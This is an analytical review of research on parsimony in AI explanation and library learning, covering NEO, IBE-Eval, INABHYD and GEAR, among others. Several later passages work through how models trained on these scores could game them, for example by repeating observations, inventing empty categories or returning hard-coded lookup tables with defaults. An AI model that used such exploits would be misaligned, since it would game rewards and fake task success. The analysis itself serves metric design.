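The accuracy gains came mostly from extra computation. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), the same researchers compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that has no library. Using GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of a sample of problems and the simpler method 23.1 per cent. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 per cent, and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini it solved 17.5 per cent against the simpler method's 35.9. The researchers also looked for lemmas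 that the model had adapted rather than copied. They found that such lemmas helped with single problems, but saw no sign that the same lemma helped with several.

The 2024 TroVE paper reported 20 per cent accuracy, against 12 for a model without a library. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave both the same 15 attempts per question in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. The model without a library rose to 24 per cent, and TroVE reached 25 after they corrected an error in how it chose its final answer. This comparison suggests that TroVE's reported gain came from having more attempts, whereas the 2024 paper had credited majority voting among its answers.

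Shared concepts may still be useful despite these results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions are too varied to share much beyond what standard Python libraries already contain. Redefining a concept that already has a short name doesn't make programs shorter. LEGO-Prover also kept every lemma it proved, and TroVE added every new function and pruned its collection from time to time. Neither applied DreamCoder's test of whether an item makes the whole collection shorter, so their failure is little evidence about that test.

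Some newer systems do better on problems that offer more chances for reuse. *DreamProver* (2026), a theorem prover with a wake-sleep cycle, cites the criticism and keeps a pruned library of lemmas from one problem to the next. On a set of theorems built so that later ones used lemmas from earlier ones, *ProofEvolve* (2026) solved 19.8 per cent when its library carried over and 7.3 per cent when the library started empty for each theorem. On ordinary competition-style theorems, the model succeeded with retrieved earlier proofs in 351 cases where it had failed without them. In 322 of these, the new proof did not copy any earlier proof word for word. Counting exact copies can therefore miss useful borrowing, although a second attempt without help might also have produced some of the successes.

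Frequent retrieval is weak evidence that a library helps. About 79 to 86 per cent of the routines that *LAGO* (2026) ran came from its library, but the paper cautions that this figure doesn't show whether the stored content helped. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a skill library with keeping the earlier tasks and feedback in the model's context. Averaged over two models and three subjects, agents that started fresh on every task scored about 47 out of 100, while agents with either kind of memory scored about 57. The library did help with tasks that call for a repeatable procedure or an exact output format. The weakest model tested, GPT-4o, stored more skills than the others and reused them less.

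The clearest evidence of reuse comes from robotics. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for 330 simulated tasks, with the same time for each task whether or not they inherited a library of skills. The library raised success rates by an average of 12.0 percentage points where a model succeeded 30 to 80 per cent of the time without it, 3.0 points where the model did worse than that, and 0.9 points where it did better. One model failed all ten trials of a task that involved picking up a banana because it turned the gripper the wrong way. It succeeded in all ten with an inherited skill that finds the banana's long axis.

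Whether a library helps also depends on its contents. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9 per cent with no library, 42.4 with its own and 60.6 with another model's. Wang and colleagues found that general routines for grasping and control carried over to new tasks, but solutions to particular tasks did not. Their system collects skills from the best program for each finished task, so their results don't show whether selecting skills by compression would produce a better library.

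*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to DreamCoder's rule. For a set of separate programs, its method samples many possible libraries and ranks them. It compressed the code 1.6 to 2 times as well as coding agents did and made fewer errors. Neither measure shows whether the library would help with new problems.

### The Neural Theorizer

Baek and colleagues' Neural Theorizer, or NEO, starts without a library and has to discover its own primitives. It learns from pairs of observations taken before and after a change. Nothing in the data indicates what happened in between or which pairs changed in the same way.

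An encoder turns the "before" observation into a list of numbers called the state. A network compares the state with the "after" observation and picks one of a fixed set of codes, and another network changes the state according to that code. Training determines what each code does. The process repeats up to a limit, which is four steps in GridWorld, the simplest test. A decoder turns the state after each step into a predicted observation. NEO's length rule then picks the number of steps k with the lowest λᵏ × error.

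Another loss term, called grounding, keeps each intermediate state close to one the encoder could have produced from a real observation. Without it, the network could reach the right answer through meaningless states, and its steps would be useless in any other explanation.

Baek and colleagues test whether NEO's explanations transfer. NEO infers a program from one pair of "before" and "after" observations, then runs it on the "before" observation of another pair that the same hidden program produced. NEO passes if the result matches that pair's "after" observation. Reproducing the first pair's "after" observation would be weak evidence, because NEO receives it as an input and the explanation could contain a copy of it.

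In GridWorld, one object moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid. One to three moves can shift it in 24 different ways. The training set always included the four straight shifts of three squares. In the hardest setting, it also included about a third of the other shifts, for a total of 11. "Up" was the only single move among these, so NEO had to work out "left", "right" and "down" by breaking up longer shifts.

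Baek and colleagues compared NEO with three systems that explain each change in a single step. The first picks a code from a list of 36. The second describes the change with a vector, a list of numbers that can vary continuously, and the third also refines the vector at test time. The table gives the share of cases each system got right.

| System | Seen combinations, transfer | Unseen combinations, same pair | Unseen combinations, transfer | Four to eight moves, transfer |
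|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One vector | 0.001 | 0.431 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One vector, refined | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NEO | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.845 |

The refined vector reproduced 73 per cent of the unseen changes but transferred none of them. It failed to transfer even on familiar combinations, so it probably recorded where the object ended up instead of how it moved. The single code did learn movements, but it had no code for unseen combinations.

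NEO's lead was smaller on harder material. In an arithmetic test, the hidden steps were multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7. When trained on a third of the combinations, NEO succeeded on 34.5 per cent of unseen combinations and only 3.8 per cent of programs with four to six steps. Sampling 1,024 programs and choosing the most common one that reproduced the pair raised these figures to 75.9 and 52.4 per cent, which suggests that NEO had learned useful steps but often chose the wrong sequence. In image editing, its average error on unseen combinations was 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the other systems and 0.21 for leaving the image unchanged. Baek and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because all three domains are artificial and have few true primitives.

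### Which way the length weight pushed

Baek and colleagues present the length rule as a form of minimum description length. They assume the shortest accurate program gives the most reusable primitives, and they define λ as greater than 1, so that every extra step raises the score (lower is better). But their appendix lists a λ of 0.95 for the GridWorld model that scored 0.933. At that value, an extra step lowers the score unless the error rises by more than about 5 per cent, so the rule favored longer programs. They used 0.95 again when training on two thirds of the combinations, and 1, which favors neither shorter nor longer programs, when training on all of them.

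They also varied λ in a version of NEO with 36 codes, more than enough to give each of the 11 training combinations its own. The third column below shows the share of test cases, across the four single moves, that at least one code could reproduce.

| Codes | λ | Single moves learned | Seen combinations, transfer | Unseen combinations, transfer | Four to eight moves, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
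| 6 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| 36 | probably 1 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.748 |
| 36 | 1.2 | 0.213 | 0.621 | 0.160 | 0.169 |

Baek and colleagues don't state λ for the second row, but one of their figures suggests that it was 1. Only the last row, where λ is 1.2, clearly penalizes length. At that setting, an extra step has to reduce the error by more than a sixth, and many codes stood for whole combinations such as "right, then down". Transfer to unseen combinations fell from 0.976 to 0.160. With λ apparently at 1, a few codes still stood for combinations, and at 0.8 the codes matched single moves. A strong preference for long programs also hurt performance, mainly on the longest tasks.

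A penalty on length therefore can't explain the result of 0.933. The comparison with the other systems supports this, because they explained everything in a single step, the shortest explanation possible, and none of them transferred to unseen combinations. Unlike those systems, NEO could build explanations from several steps, each of which had to lead to a sensible state. Removing the grounding term reduced every transfer score to zero.

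NEO's programs still didn't grow without limit. At λ values of 0.8 and 1, their average length stayed close to that of the true programs. Accuracy was enough to stop them at about the right length, because once the object is on the right square, another move takes it off and raises the error by far more than the rule allows.

A mild penalty could still be useful. When λ is 1.01, an extra step only has to reduce the error by about 1 per cent to offset the penalty. In image editing, λ was 1.01 in some runs and fell from 1.05 to 1 in others, and in arithmetic it fell from 1.01 to 0.99. Baek and colleagues lowered it during training so that NEO would find single steps first and then learn to combine them. But they tested different values of λ only in GridWorld, so there is no direct evidence that the mild penalty helped.

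NEO's theories are arguably still parsimonious, because a few primitives explain many changes. In the arithmetic test, NEO had 16 codes available and used only those that matched the four true multiplications. But the loss does not penalize the number of codes in use, so NEO learned this small vocabulary without being rewarded for it.

### Short explanations against shared concepts

The trouble with λ = 1.2 arises because the rule compares the possible programs for one pair at a time, and for that pair alone a single step is best. Having "right" as a separate step helps only in other explanations that also need it.

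In GridWorld, for example, a system could have one code for each of the 11 training combinations or one for each of the four moves. The right-hand columns add a penalty of one or three steps for each code in the vocabulary.

| Vocabulary | Codes | Steps in the 11 explanations | Total at 1 step per code | Total at 3 steps per code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code per combination | 11 | 11 | 22 | 44 |
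| One code per move | 4 | 27 | 31 | 39 |

If only the length of the explanations counts, storing whole combinations is better, with a total of 11 steps against 27 for single moves. Storing single moves becomes better once the penalty for each stored code exceeds about 2.3 steps. For all 24 combinations, the threshold drops to 1.6, because the same four codes cover more combinations. A designer who wants shared concepts therefore has to penalize the size of the vocabulary as well as the length of the explanations, and make the vocabulary penalty large enough.

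DreamCoder's objective penalizes the number of bits needed to encode its library of functions. Its wake phase favors short solutions to individual tasks, but the abstraction phase then rewrites those solutions, which can make a program longer until the shared part is named. DreamCoder can also keep both a combination and its parts, because it defines new functions in terms of old ones, whereas NEO's codes can't contain other codes.

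Penalizing larger vocabularies still favors concepts that were useful in the past. Hernandez Cano and colleagues had 60 people build patterns out of simple shapes and let them save any part as a helper for later patterns. In one version, each pattern extended an earlier one. In the other, every group of four patterns shared a hidden part, and no pattern in a group was a good starting point for the rest. A program that saved only its complete solutions finished the first version, but in the second it failed from the ninth pattern on.

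A program that chose its helpers by DreamCoder's kind of compression finished both versions. But in the second version, the helpers people chose shortened the full set of solutions, including those still to come, more than the program's helpers did. They also did better than helpers from GPT-5.2. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose concepts partly by anticipating what later tasks will need. The comparison favors people somewhat, because it uses the helpers saved most often across all participants, which filters out individual mistakes.

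## Scoring language models' explanations for parsimony

Programs and equations have a definite length once someone chooses an encoding, but language models mostly write their explanations in ordinary English. To score those explanations for parsimony, a designer has to decide whether to count inference steps, new concepts, words or separate assumptions. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly to rank or grade finished explanations rather than to train models.

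### IBE-Eval

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) described an early attempt to score language models' explanations, called IBE-Eval, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. It works on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. A language model writes an explanation for each answer as a chain of if–then steps, along with the assumption behind each step and a summary. IBE-Eval scores both explanations on four criteria and picks the answer whose explanation scores higher.

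- **Consistency.** GPT-3.5 translates the steps into a logic program, and a solver tries to prove the conclusion from the premise. The score is 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Parsimony.** This has two measures. Proof depth is the number of rules in the proof, and concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the question nor the answer.
- **Coherence.** A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another rates each if–then step, and IBE-Eval averages the ratings.
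- **Uncertainty.** A model trained on people's ratings of how certain a sentence sounds measures hedging, such as "may" and "probably".

Dalal and colleagues set the weights by linear regression. They labeled each training explanation 1 if it supported the correct answer and 0 if it supported the wrong one, then fitted the weights that best predicted these labels. The weights therefore reflect what went with correct answers on these questions, rather than a theory of what makes an explanation good.

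The table gives the share of questions on which IBE-Eval picked the correct answer, averaged over three models (GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) and two question sets. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Measure | Used alone | Added to the measures above it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Proof depth | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Concept drift | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Coherence | 60.0% | 70.5% |
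| Uncertainty | 61.8% | 73.0% |

The full system scored 70 to 77 per cent, depending on the model and question set. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, scored 43 to 63 per cent. Two of the researchers, who saw only a sample of the paired explanations, scored 90 per cent or more.

Hedging was the best single measure, narrowly ahead of concept drift. The two parsimony measures together added 14 points, more than coherence and uncertainty did, although each measure's contribution depends on the order in which one adds them. Consistency hardly helped, because the models could also construct valid proofs for wrong answers by adding premises. The parsimony measures detect these extra premises. On average, explanations of wrong answers had 6 per cent deeper proofs and introduced 10 per cent more new concepts.

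So parsimony gave some information about which answer was right, at least when IBE-Eval compared two explanations by the same model. Comparisons between models are less reliable. *PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) reused three of the criteria on 20 questions and printed one example in full. In that example, a cat chased a bird, and the two possible effects were that the bird flew away or that it caught a worm.

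| Writer | New concepts, "flew away" | New concepts, "caught a worm" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 2 |

Each model needed fewer new concepts to explain the sensible answer. But GPT-3.5's story about the worm, with 2 new concepts, looks more parsimonious than GPT-4o's account of the bird flying away, with 6, because GPT-4o's account includes more intermediate steps. A reward based on this count would favor the least detailed explanations.

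The criteria can also conflict. In another example from Quan and colleagues, a proof checker rejected the explanation that a crying infant is unhappy, because the conclusion was about a "baby". The explanation passed after GPT-4o added that an infant is a type of baby. A reward for formal consistency encourages a model to state obvious facts that a reward for parsimony encourages it to omit.

Dalal and colleagues did not train a model on their scores, and some of the measures would probably stop working if they did. Hedging helped identify weak answers because the models hedged more when defending them and were not rewarded for sounding certain. A model rewarded for hedging less could delete "may" from every explanation, right or wrong. Better reasoning can also come with more hedging. When Salimi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to cover the evidence and reason from it,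 accuracy rose, and so did their measure of hedging in its reasoning, from 0.87 to 1.37.

A more mechanical flaw in the depth measure is that IBE-Eval gives an explanation a proof depth of zero, the best possible value, when the solver finds no proof. Only the consistency score penalizes the explanation for the failed proof.

### Counting tokens

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, use a cruder measure, the length of the text. They work on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles like the ones CompressARC solved but with smaller grids. GPT-4 proposes several hypotheses in English, each with an overall rule and notes on individual objects. The score for a hypothesis is its accuracy on the example grids multiplied by

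simplicity = 1 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min).

L is the length of a hypothesis in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest hypotheses in the pool.

The longest hypothesis always gets a simplicity of zero, and so a score of zero, even if it is the only correct one. The other scores depend on what else is in the pool. Suppose three hypotheses have 40, 50 and 60 tokens and accuracies of 0.6, 0.9 and 1. They score 0.6, 0.45 and 0, so the least accurate one ranks first. If GPT-4 then adds a useless hypothesis of 140 tokens, the first three score 0.6, 0.81 and 0.8, and the second one ranks first. Solomonoff's prior, which inspired the method, avoids this because each extra bit halves a program's weight regardless of the other programs.

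Barber and colleagues compared their length-based ranking with a standard method that weights hypotheses by fit alone, using three puzzles of 25 cells each. Their ranking got 16 cells right on the first puzzle, and the standard method got 12. Both methods got all 25 right on the second, and on the third their ranking got 15 and the standard method got 16. This is too little evidence to favor either method. The standard method's weights also fall much more steeply as errors accumulate, so the four extra cells on the first puzzle may have come entirely from spreading the weight more evenly, rather than from favoring simplicity.

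The second puzzle shows how scoring by length can reward a wrong rule. The correct transformation moves a shape to the center of the grid. The length-based method gave 18 per cent of the weight to the hypothesis "Unique shape rotates 90° counterclockwise", while the other method gave it 3 per cent.

Token count measures how much text a reader needs if they already know the language and can fill in what the text leaves out. "Make the pattern symmetrical" takes only a few tokens, but it leaves out the axis, and a program that carried it out would have to define symmetry. Common words usually take one token and rare words several, so the count also depends on how common the words are. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to how the text is split into tokens and how the prompt is worded.

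Under minimum description length, a vague rule can be stated in few bits, but correcting its predictions takes many more. The accuracy term here is meant to penalize vagueness in the same way. But an interpreter must first turn the English rule into a predicted grid, and a capable one may repair a vague rule by guessing the intended meaning. The rule would then score well because of knowledge that the interpreter supplied.

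### Hidden facts in invented worlds

*Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) avoids some of these problems by counting assumptions. Its benchmark, INABHYD, generates small worlds in formal logic and translates them into English. Each world is a tree of categories. With familiar categories, for example, tigers and cats are felines, and felines are mammals. Categories have members and properties, so Alice may be a cat and all felines may be "not slow".

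The generator hides some facts and lists observations that follow from the hidden and visible facts together. The language model must propose hypotheses that explain the observations. A hidden fact can be a property of a category (all cats are cute), an individual's membership in a category (Amy is a cat) or a link between categories (all cats are felines). The actual problems use made-up categories such as "dalpist" and "rompus", so a model can't answer from prior knowledge about animals.

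Sun and Saparov grade the answers in three ways, two of which are weak and strong accuracy. Weak accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's hypotheses explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share on which the hypotheses exactly match the hidden facts, which are the simplest explanation. A model that just repeats the observations as its hypotheses would score 100% on weak accuracy and 0% on strong accuracy.

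The third grade is a quality score. It is zero if any observation remains unexplained. Otherwise it is

quality = (uses per proposed hypothesis) / (uses per hidden fact),

where a "use" is one appearance as a premise in the proof of an observation.

In the paper's example, the observations are that Fae is strong, not slow and warm-blooded, that Sam, Alice and Bob are hairy, and that Jack, Noah and Oliver are mammals. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each explains three observations, which makes nine uses of three facts. A model might instead propose these five hypotheses:

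| Hypothesis | Uses |
|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The five hypotheses are used ten times to explain nine observations, because two of them explain why Alice, a cat, is hairy. The average is 10/5 = 2 uses per hypothesis, compared with 9/3 = 3 for the hidden facts, so the quality score is 2/3, or 0.67. Repeating the nine observations as hypotheses would score 0.33. All five hypotheses are true in this world, but the set loses points because one statement about rodents could have replaced the two about rats and squirrels.

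Sun and Saparov tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 100 problems per setting. With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80 per cent on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden facts, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 per cent when the height rose from 1 to 2. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, so the structure of the tree must have caused much of the difficulty.

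The gap between the two kinds of accuracy also widened as the trees grew. At height 4, problems averaged 47 visible facts, 20 observations and 6.6 hidden facts. Every model still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low, so the models could often find an explanation without finding the simplest one.

Sun and Saparov read 200 responses to identify the common mistakes, then had GPT-4o classify the rest. At every tree height, the most common mistake was to ignore the tree and add unnecessary hypotheses, such as "all ragdolls are cute" alongside "all cats are cute". Some models reversed a rule, concluding that all mammals are cats, or repeated an observation as its own explanation. Others brought in categories that weren't in the problem.

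Eight worked examples in the prompt improved strong accuracy and quality on the taller trees, but only when the examples had trees of the same height. Examples with a single hidden fact and a tree of height 1 made no significant difference, so the models didn't learn a general preference for simple explanations from easy examples.

Sun and Saparov also ask whether fine-tuning a model on these problems would improve its performance on real-world tasks. It would be hard to attribute any gain to parsimony, because practice at abduction can itself improve performance. Salimi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their four models, on other abductive puzzles and rewarded only correct answers. Its average score on 11 unseen tasks rose by 5.9 points. The training method also matters, since the average fell by 0.4 points when they instead trained the model to imitate written solutions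 to those puzzles.

### The quality score as a reward

Sun and Saparov suggest reinforcement learning with a reward for parsimony. Their quality score is the obvious candidate for that reward, since a program can compute it without a judge, but it would need changes first.

One difficulty is that the score drops to zero if a single observation is left unexplained. In the example with Fae, a model can always get 0.33 by repeating the observations. If it tries to infer the hidden facts instead, it may get 1, or it may miss something and get 0. A model that succeeds less than a third of the time would score higher on average by repeating the observations. On the taller trees, where strong accuracy is extremely low, training could reinforce this repetition, a mistake the models already make.

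The formula, as printed, also has no term for false predictions, so a rule can go far beyond the evidence without losing points. If there is only one hidden fact, an over-general rule can at best tie with the true explanation, because each observation uses the rule once, but with several hidden facts it can score higher.

For example, in one of Sun and Saparov's problems, the hidden facts are that dalpists are rompuses, that dalpists are rainy and that Jerry is a dalpist. The proofs of the nine observations use these facts ten times in total. Suppose a model proposes "rompuses are rainy" in place of "dalpists are rainy". Explaining why Barbara, a dalpist, is rainy now takes two hypotheses instead of one, because the proof must also use the hypothesis that dalpists are rompuses. The same is true for the other two rainy dalpists. This adds three uses without adding a hypothesis, so the score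 rises to 1.3. Yet the new rule also implies that rompuses that aren't dalpists are rainy, which no observation supports.

Inventing an empty category works as well. A model could say that dalpists are "blobs", that blobs are rompuses and that blobs are rainy.

| Hypotheses | Number | Uses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden facts | 3 | 10 | 1.00 |
| "Rompuses are rainy" replaces "dalpists are rainy" | 3 | 13 | 1.30 |
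| One empty category added | 4 | 16 | 1.20 |
| Two empty categories in a chain | 5 | 22 | 1.32 |

Each additional link in the chain adds one hypothesis and six uses, so the score keeps rising toward 1.8. The formula rewards a high average number of uses, and a pointless hypothesis raises the average if enough proofs have to use it. A model trained on this reward could learn to add assumptions, which the score is meant to discourage.

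Even if a designer rejected categories that don't appear in the problem and capped the score at 1, the over-general rule would still tie with the correct one. Some existing rewards do penalize extra predictions. RLF-KG, as described in the survey by Salimi and colleagues, uses a Jaccard-style overlap, which divides the number of facts that are both predicted and observed by the number that are either. In INABHYD, this would penalize even the correct rule. "Dalpists are rainy" predicts rain for all six dalpists in the problem, but the observations mention only three of them, so the correct rule would score 0.5, while repeating the three observations would score 1.

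But an unobserved fact isn't necessarily false. A better check would withhold some facts about the world and test the hypotheses on them, which is easy when a program generated the world. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating abduction, likewise checks whether hypotheses make testable predictions about unseen cases.

In INABHYD, the reference answer is the simplest one by construction. The generator starts with a few general facts and derives the observations from them. To hide the rule that a category has some property, for instance, it picks one member from the top of the tree, one from the bottom and one from another level, and reports that all three have the property. These observations support the rule, but they would be the same in a world where the three members had the property for separate reasons and the rule was false. The generator never builds such a world. A high score therefore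 shows that a model can find the simplest explanation, but not that the simplest explanation is more likely to be true.

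## Training language models on the coverage and diversity of their hypotheses

Sun and Saparov grade a model's hypotheses against a single simplest answer. *GEAR*, published by Kaiyu He, Peilin Wu and colleagues in September 2025, uses no reference answer. It scores a set of hypotheses on whether they fit the observations, how widely they make predictions (coverage) and how much they disagree with one another (diversity), then trains small language models on these scores. Neither coverage nor diversity rewards simplicity. Wide coverage is a kind of scope, and diversity is a virtue of a set of explanations rather than of any one of them.

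### Three measures without an answer key

In GEAR, every hypothesis is a short Python function that turns an input into an output. Suppose the only observation is that input 2 gives output 4, and the test inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Hypothesis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the input | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| Square the input | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 100% |
| Divide 8 by the input | none | 8 | 4 | 2.67 | 75% |

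A hypothesis is consistent if it gives the right output for every observation, as all three do. Its generalizability is its coverage, the share of test inputs for which it makes any prediction.

Diversity has two measures. The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. Here the four inputs get 1, 3, 1 and 3 different predictions, so γ is 2. The second, β, is the average difference between pairs of hypotheses. Doubling and squaring make six different predictions between them and share two, so their difference is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The other two pairs each share one prediction out of six, so their difference is 0.83. Averaging the three pairs gives a β of 0.78.

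He and colleagues take the case for coverage from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory making more predictions gives scientists more chances to refute it, and so earns more credit if it survives. For diversity, they cite Thomas Chamberlin's "multiple working hypotheses", which is meant to keep scientists from growing too fond of one theory, and John Platt's point that scientists can use rival hypotheses to identify a decisive experiment. They reject inference to the best explanation as a basis for grading because it doesn't specify what "best" means, so a benchmark with a single right answer depends on its annotators' taste.

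GEAR uses only part of Popper's view, though. It counts predictions but doesn't test them, so a theory that is wrong about every new case still gets a full coverage score.

### What nine models produced

The evaluation used four sets of puzzles: two with colored grids, one with lists of numbers, and one about which objects switch on a device. The researchers showed each model one to four observations, asked for a hypothesis, and then kept asking for a different one until the model had given three bad ones. A hypothesis counted as bad if it didn't run, contradicted an observation, or shared at least 80 per cent of its predictions with earlier hypotheses.

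The nine models wrote 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 problems, and 35 per cent of the hypotheses were consistent. The consistency rate, averaged over the four sets, was 72 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 67 per cent for o4-mini, but 25 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 18 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. These models are now old. Among the open models, diversity depended little on size.

He and colleagues then tested the consistent hypotheses on further observations from the same puzzles. They conclude that answer keys mark about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. But "plausible" means only that a hypothesis fitted the few observations the model had seen. The rejected hypotheses contradicted other observations, so it was correct to mark them wrong. It is fair to complain that an answer key is a poor guide to how well a model reasoned from one or two examples, but a rule that merely memorized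 those examples would also count among the plausible 80 per cent.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using small worlds in which a program can list every admissible hypothesis that fits the data. It measures the share of the list that a model finds. Models mostly proposed valid hypotheses, but as the list grew they kept proposing the same few. Drawing more samples doesn't help much. If five hypotheses have 99 per cent of a model's probability, 100 samples will contain on average at most six different ones. This is a reason to change the model itself, as GEAR tries to do.

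### From scores to preference pairs

He and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They built the pairs from the hypotheses that the nine models had already written, using three rules in order:

- Code that runs beats code that doesn't (159,981 pairs).
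- If both run, a consistent hypothesis beats an inconsistent one (429,980 pairs).
- If both are consistent, the higher GEAR score wins (249,561 pairs).

The GEAR score depends on which hypotheses, up to two, the model has already proposed:

score = (coverage + increase in γ + increase in β) / 3.

As evidence that the score is useful, they report that the higher-scoring of two hypotheses was usually more likely to fit hidden observations. The advantage shrank as they added hidden observations, and part of it comes from the design of the test. They discarded every case in which an earlier hypothesis already fitted the hidden observations, so a new hypothesis had to differ from the earlier ones to be right.

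Training started from equal numbers of the three kinds of pair. After every 1,280 examples, a curriculum adjusted the mix to give more weight to whichever kind the model was learning fastest. This is meant to let the model learn to write working code and fit the data first, then move on to diversity. But the published settings allow only small shifts. Each kind's weight is 0.1 plus its recent improvement, which is capped at 0.03, so its share of the mix always stays between about 28 and 39 per cent.

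### What three small models gained

The test used new problems from the same four sets, with three hypotheses per problem. The table shows each model's results before and after training with the curriculum. A problem counts as solved if a hypothesis passes the benchmark's own test cases.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | NextCoder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the code format | 14.9% → 97.0% | 98.8% → 99.7% | 86.3% → 99.1% |
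| Consistent | 0.2% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 4.1% | 1.3% → 3.0% |
| Coverage | 100% → 100% | 98.7% → 100% | 100% → 99.1% |
| β | 0.000 → 0.196 | 0.032 → 0.073 | 0.140 → 0.182 |
| γ | 1.000 → 1.179 | 1.001 → 1.052 | 1.081 → 1.151 |
| Solved by the first hypothesis | 0.0% → 3.5% | 3.5% → 6.6% | 2.5% → 6.5% |
| Solved by one of three | 0.4% → 6.5% | 6.8% → 9.5% | 5.5% → 9.2% |

All three models solved more problems, although they saw no reference hypotheses in training. But at least 95 per cent of their hypotheses still failed to fit the examples, so the diversity figures are based on the few that fit.

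Coverage had almost no room to rise because nearly any program that runs returns something. The exceptions were mostly infinite loops and programs that ran out of memory. Similarly, *IdeaScientist* (2026) trains agents to propose research ideas, and the part of its reward that needed no reference started high, so it had less room to improve than the parts that compared outputs with references.

To find out which kinds of pairs mattered, He and colleagues also trained on each kind alone. The figures are the share of problems solved by one of three hypotheses.

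| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | NextCoder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Code format only | 4.1% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Consistency only | 2.8% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| GEAR score only | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All three, equal shares | 4.9% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| All three, curriculum | 6.5% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

Training on coverage and diversity alone left Qwen and NextCoder slightly worse than no training. It didn't reliably raise diversity either, since β fell from 0.032 to 0.023 for Qwen and stayed at zero for Llama. Consistency alone did better than the equal mix on two of the three models. He et al. argue that a model needs all three objectives because they form a hierarchy, in which a hypothesis has to run and fit before its diversity counts. The curriculum's results support this, but a run with format and consistency pairs and no GEAR-score pairs, which would settle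 the question, is missing. The small change in the mix also made a surprisingly large difference, some of which may be chance variation between training runs.

Some of the small models' gains may also have come from imitating stronger models. The pairs included hypotheses from o1 and o4-mini, which wrote a disproportionate share of the consistent ones, so preferring a consistent hypothesis often meant preferring a stronger model's work.

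### The patched lookup table

GEAR's example of a bad hypothesis is a lookup table that stores the observations and returns no output for any other input. It is consistent with the observations but has the lowest possible coverage. Adding one line of code that returns a default value for all other inputs gives the table full coverage, but it still doesn't capture any rule behind the observations. For example, a program could return 4 when the input is 2, and 7 for every other input.

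The score favors it. Suppose a model has already proposed doubling, and the next hypothesis is one of these:

| New hypothesis | Coverage | Increase in γ | Increase in β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the input | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Divide 8 by the input | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Return 4 for 2, otherwise 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A preference pair made from the first and last rows would train the model to choose the table over squaring. The model could then repeat the trick by changing the 7 to an 8. This second table would score 0.58, while squaring after that would score only 0.48. On the number-list puzzles, which have 14,101 test inputs, three such tables agree on at most the four observed inputs, so their γ would be almost exactly 3 and their β almost exactly 1, the highest values three hypotheses can reach.

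None of the filters that He and colleagues describe would remove these tables. The code runs, fits the observations, and repeats far less than 80 per cent of earlier predictions. Only the puzzles about switching on a device limit how many such tables can pass, because they have just two sensible outputs and a third table would have to repeat one of them. The prompts include the instruction "no hard-coding", but neither the filters nor the score checks for hard-coding.

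The results suggest that the trained models didn't learn the trick to any great extent. Accuracy rose, even though patched tables would rarely pass new test cases, and γ stayed below 1.2. The training method also offers some protection, because the pairs came from a fixed pool and a model could learn the trick only if the pool already contained it. He and colleagues don't report how many of the 17,835 consistent hypotheses were patched tables. Reinforcement learning has no fixed pool, so a model could find the trick by itself.

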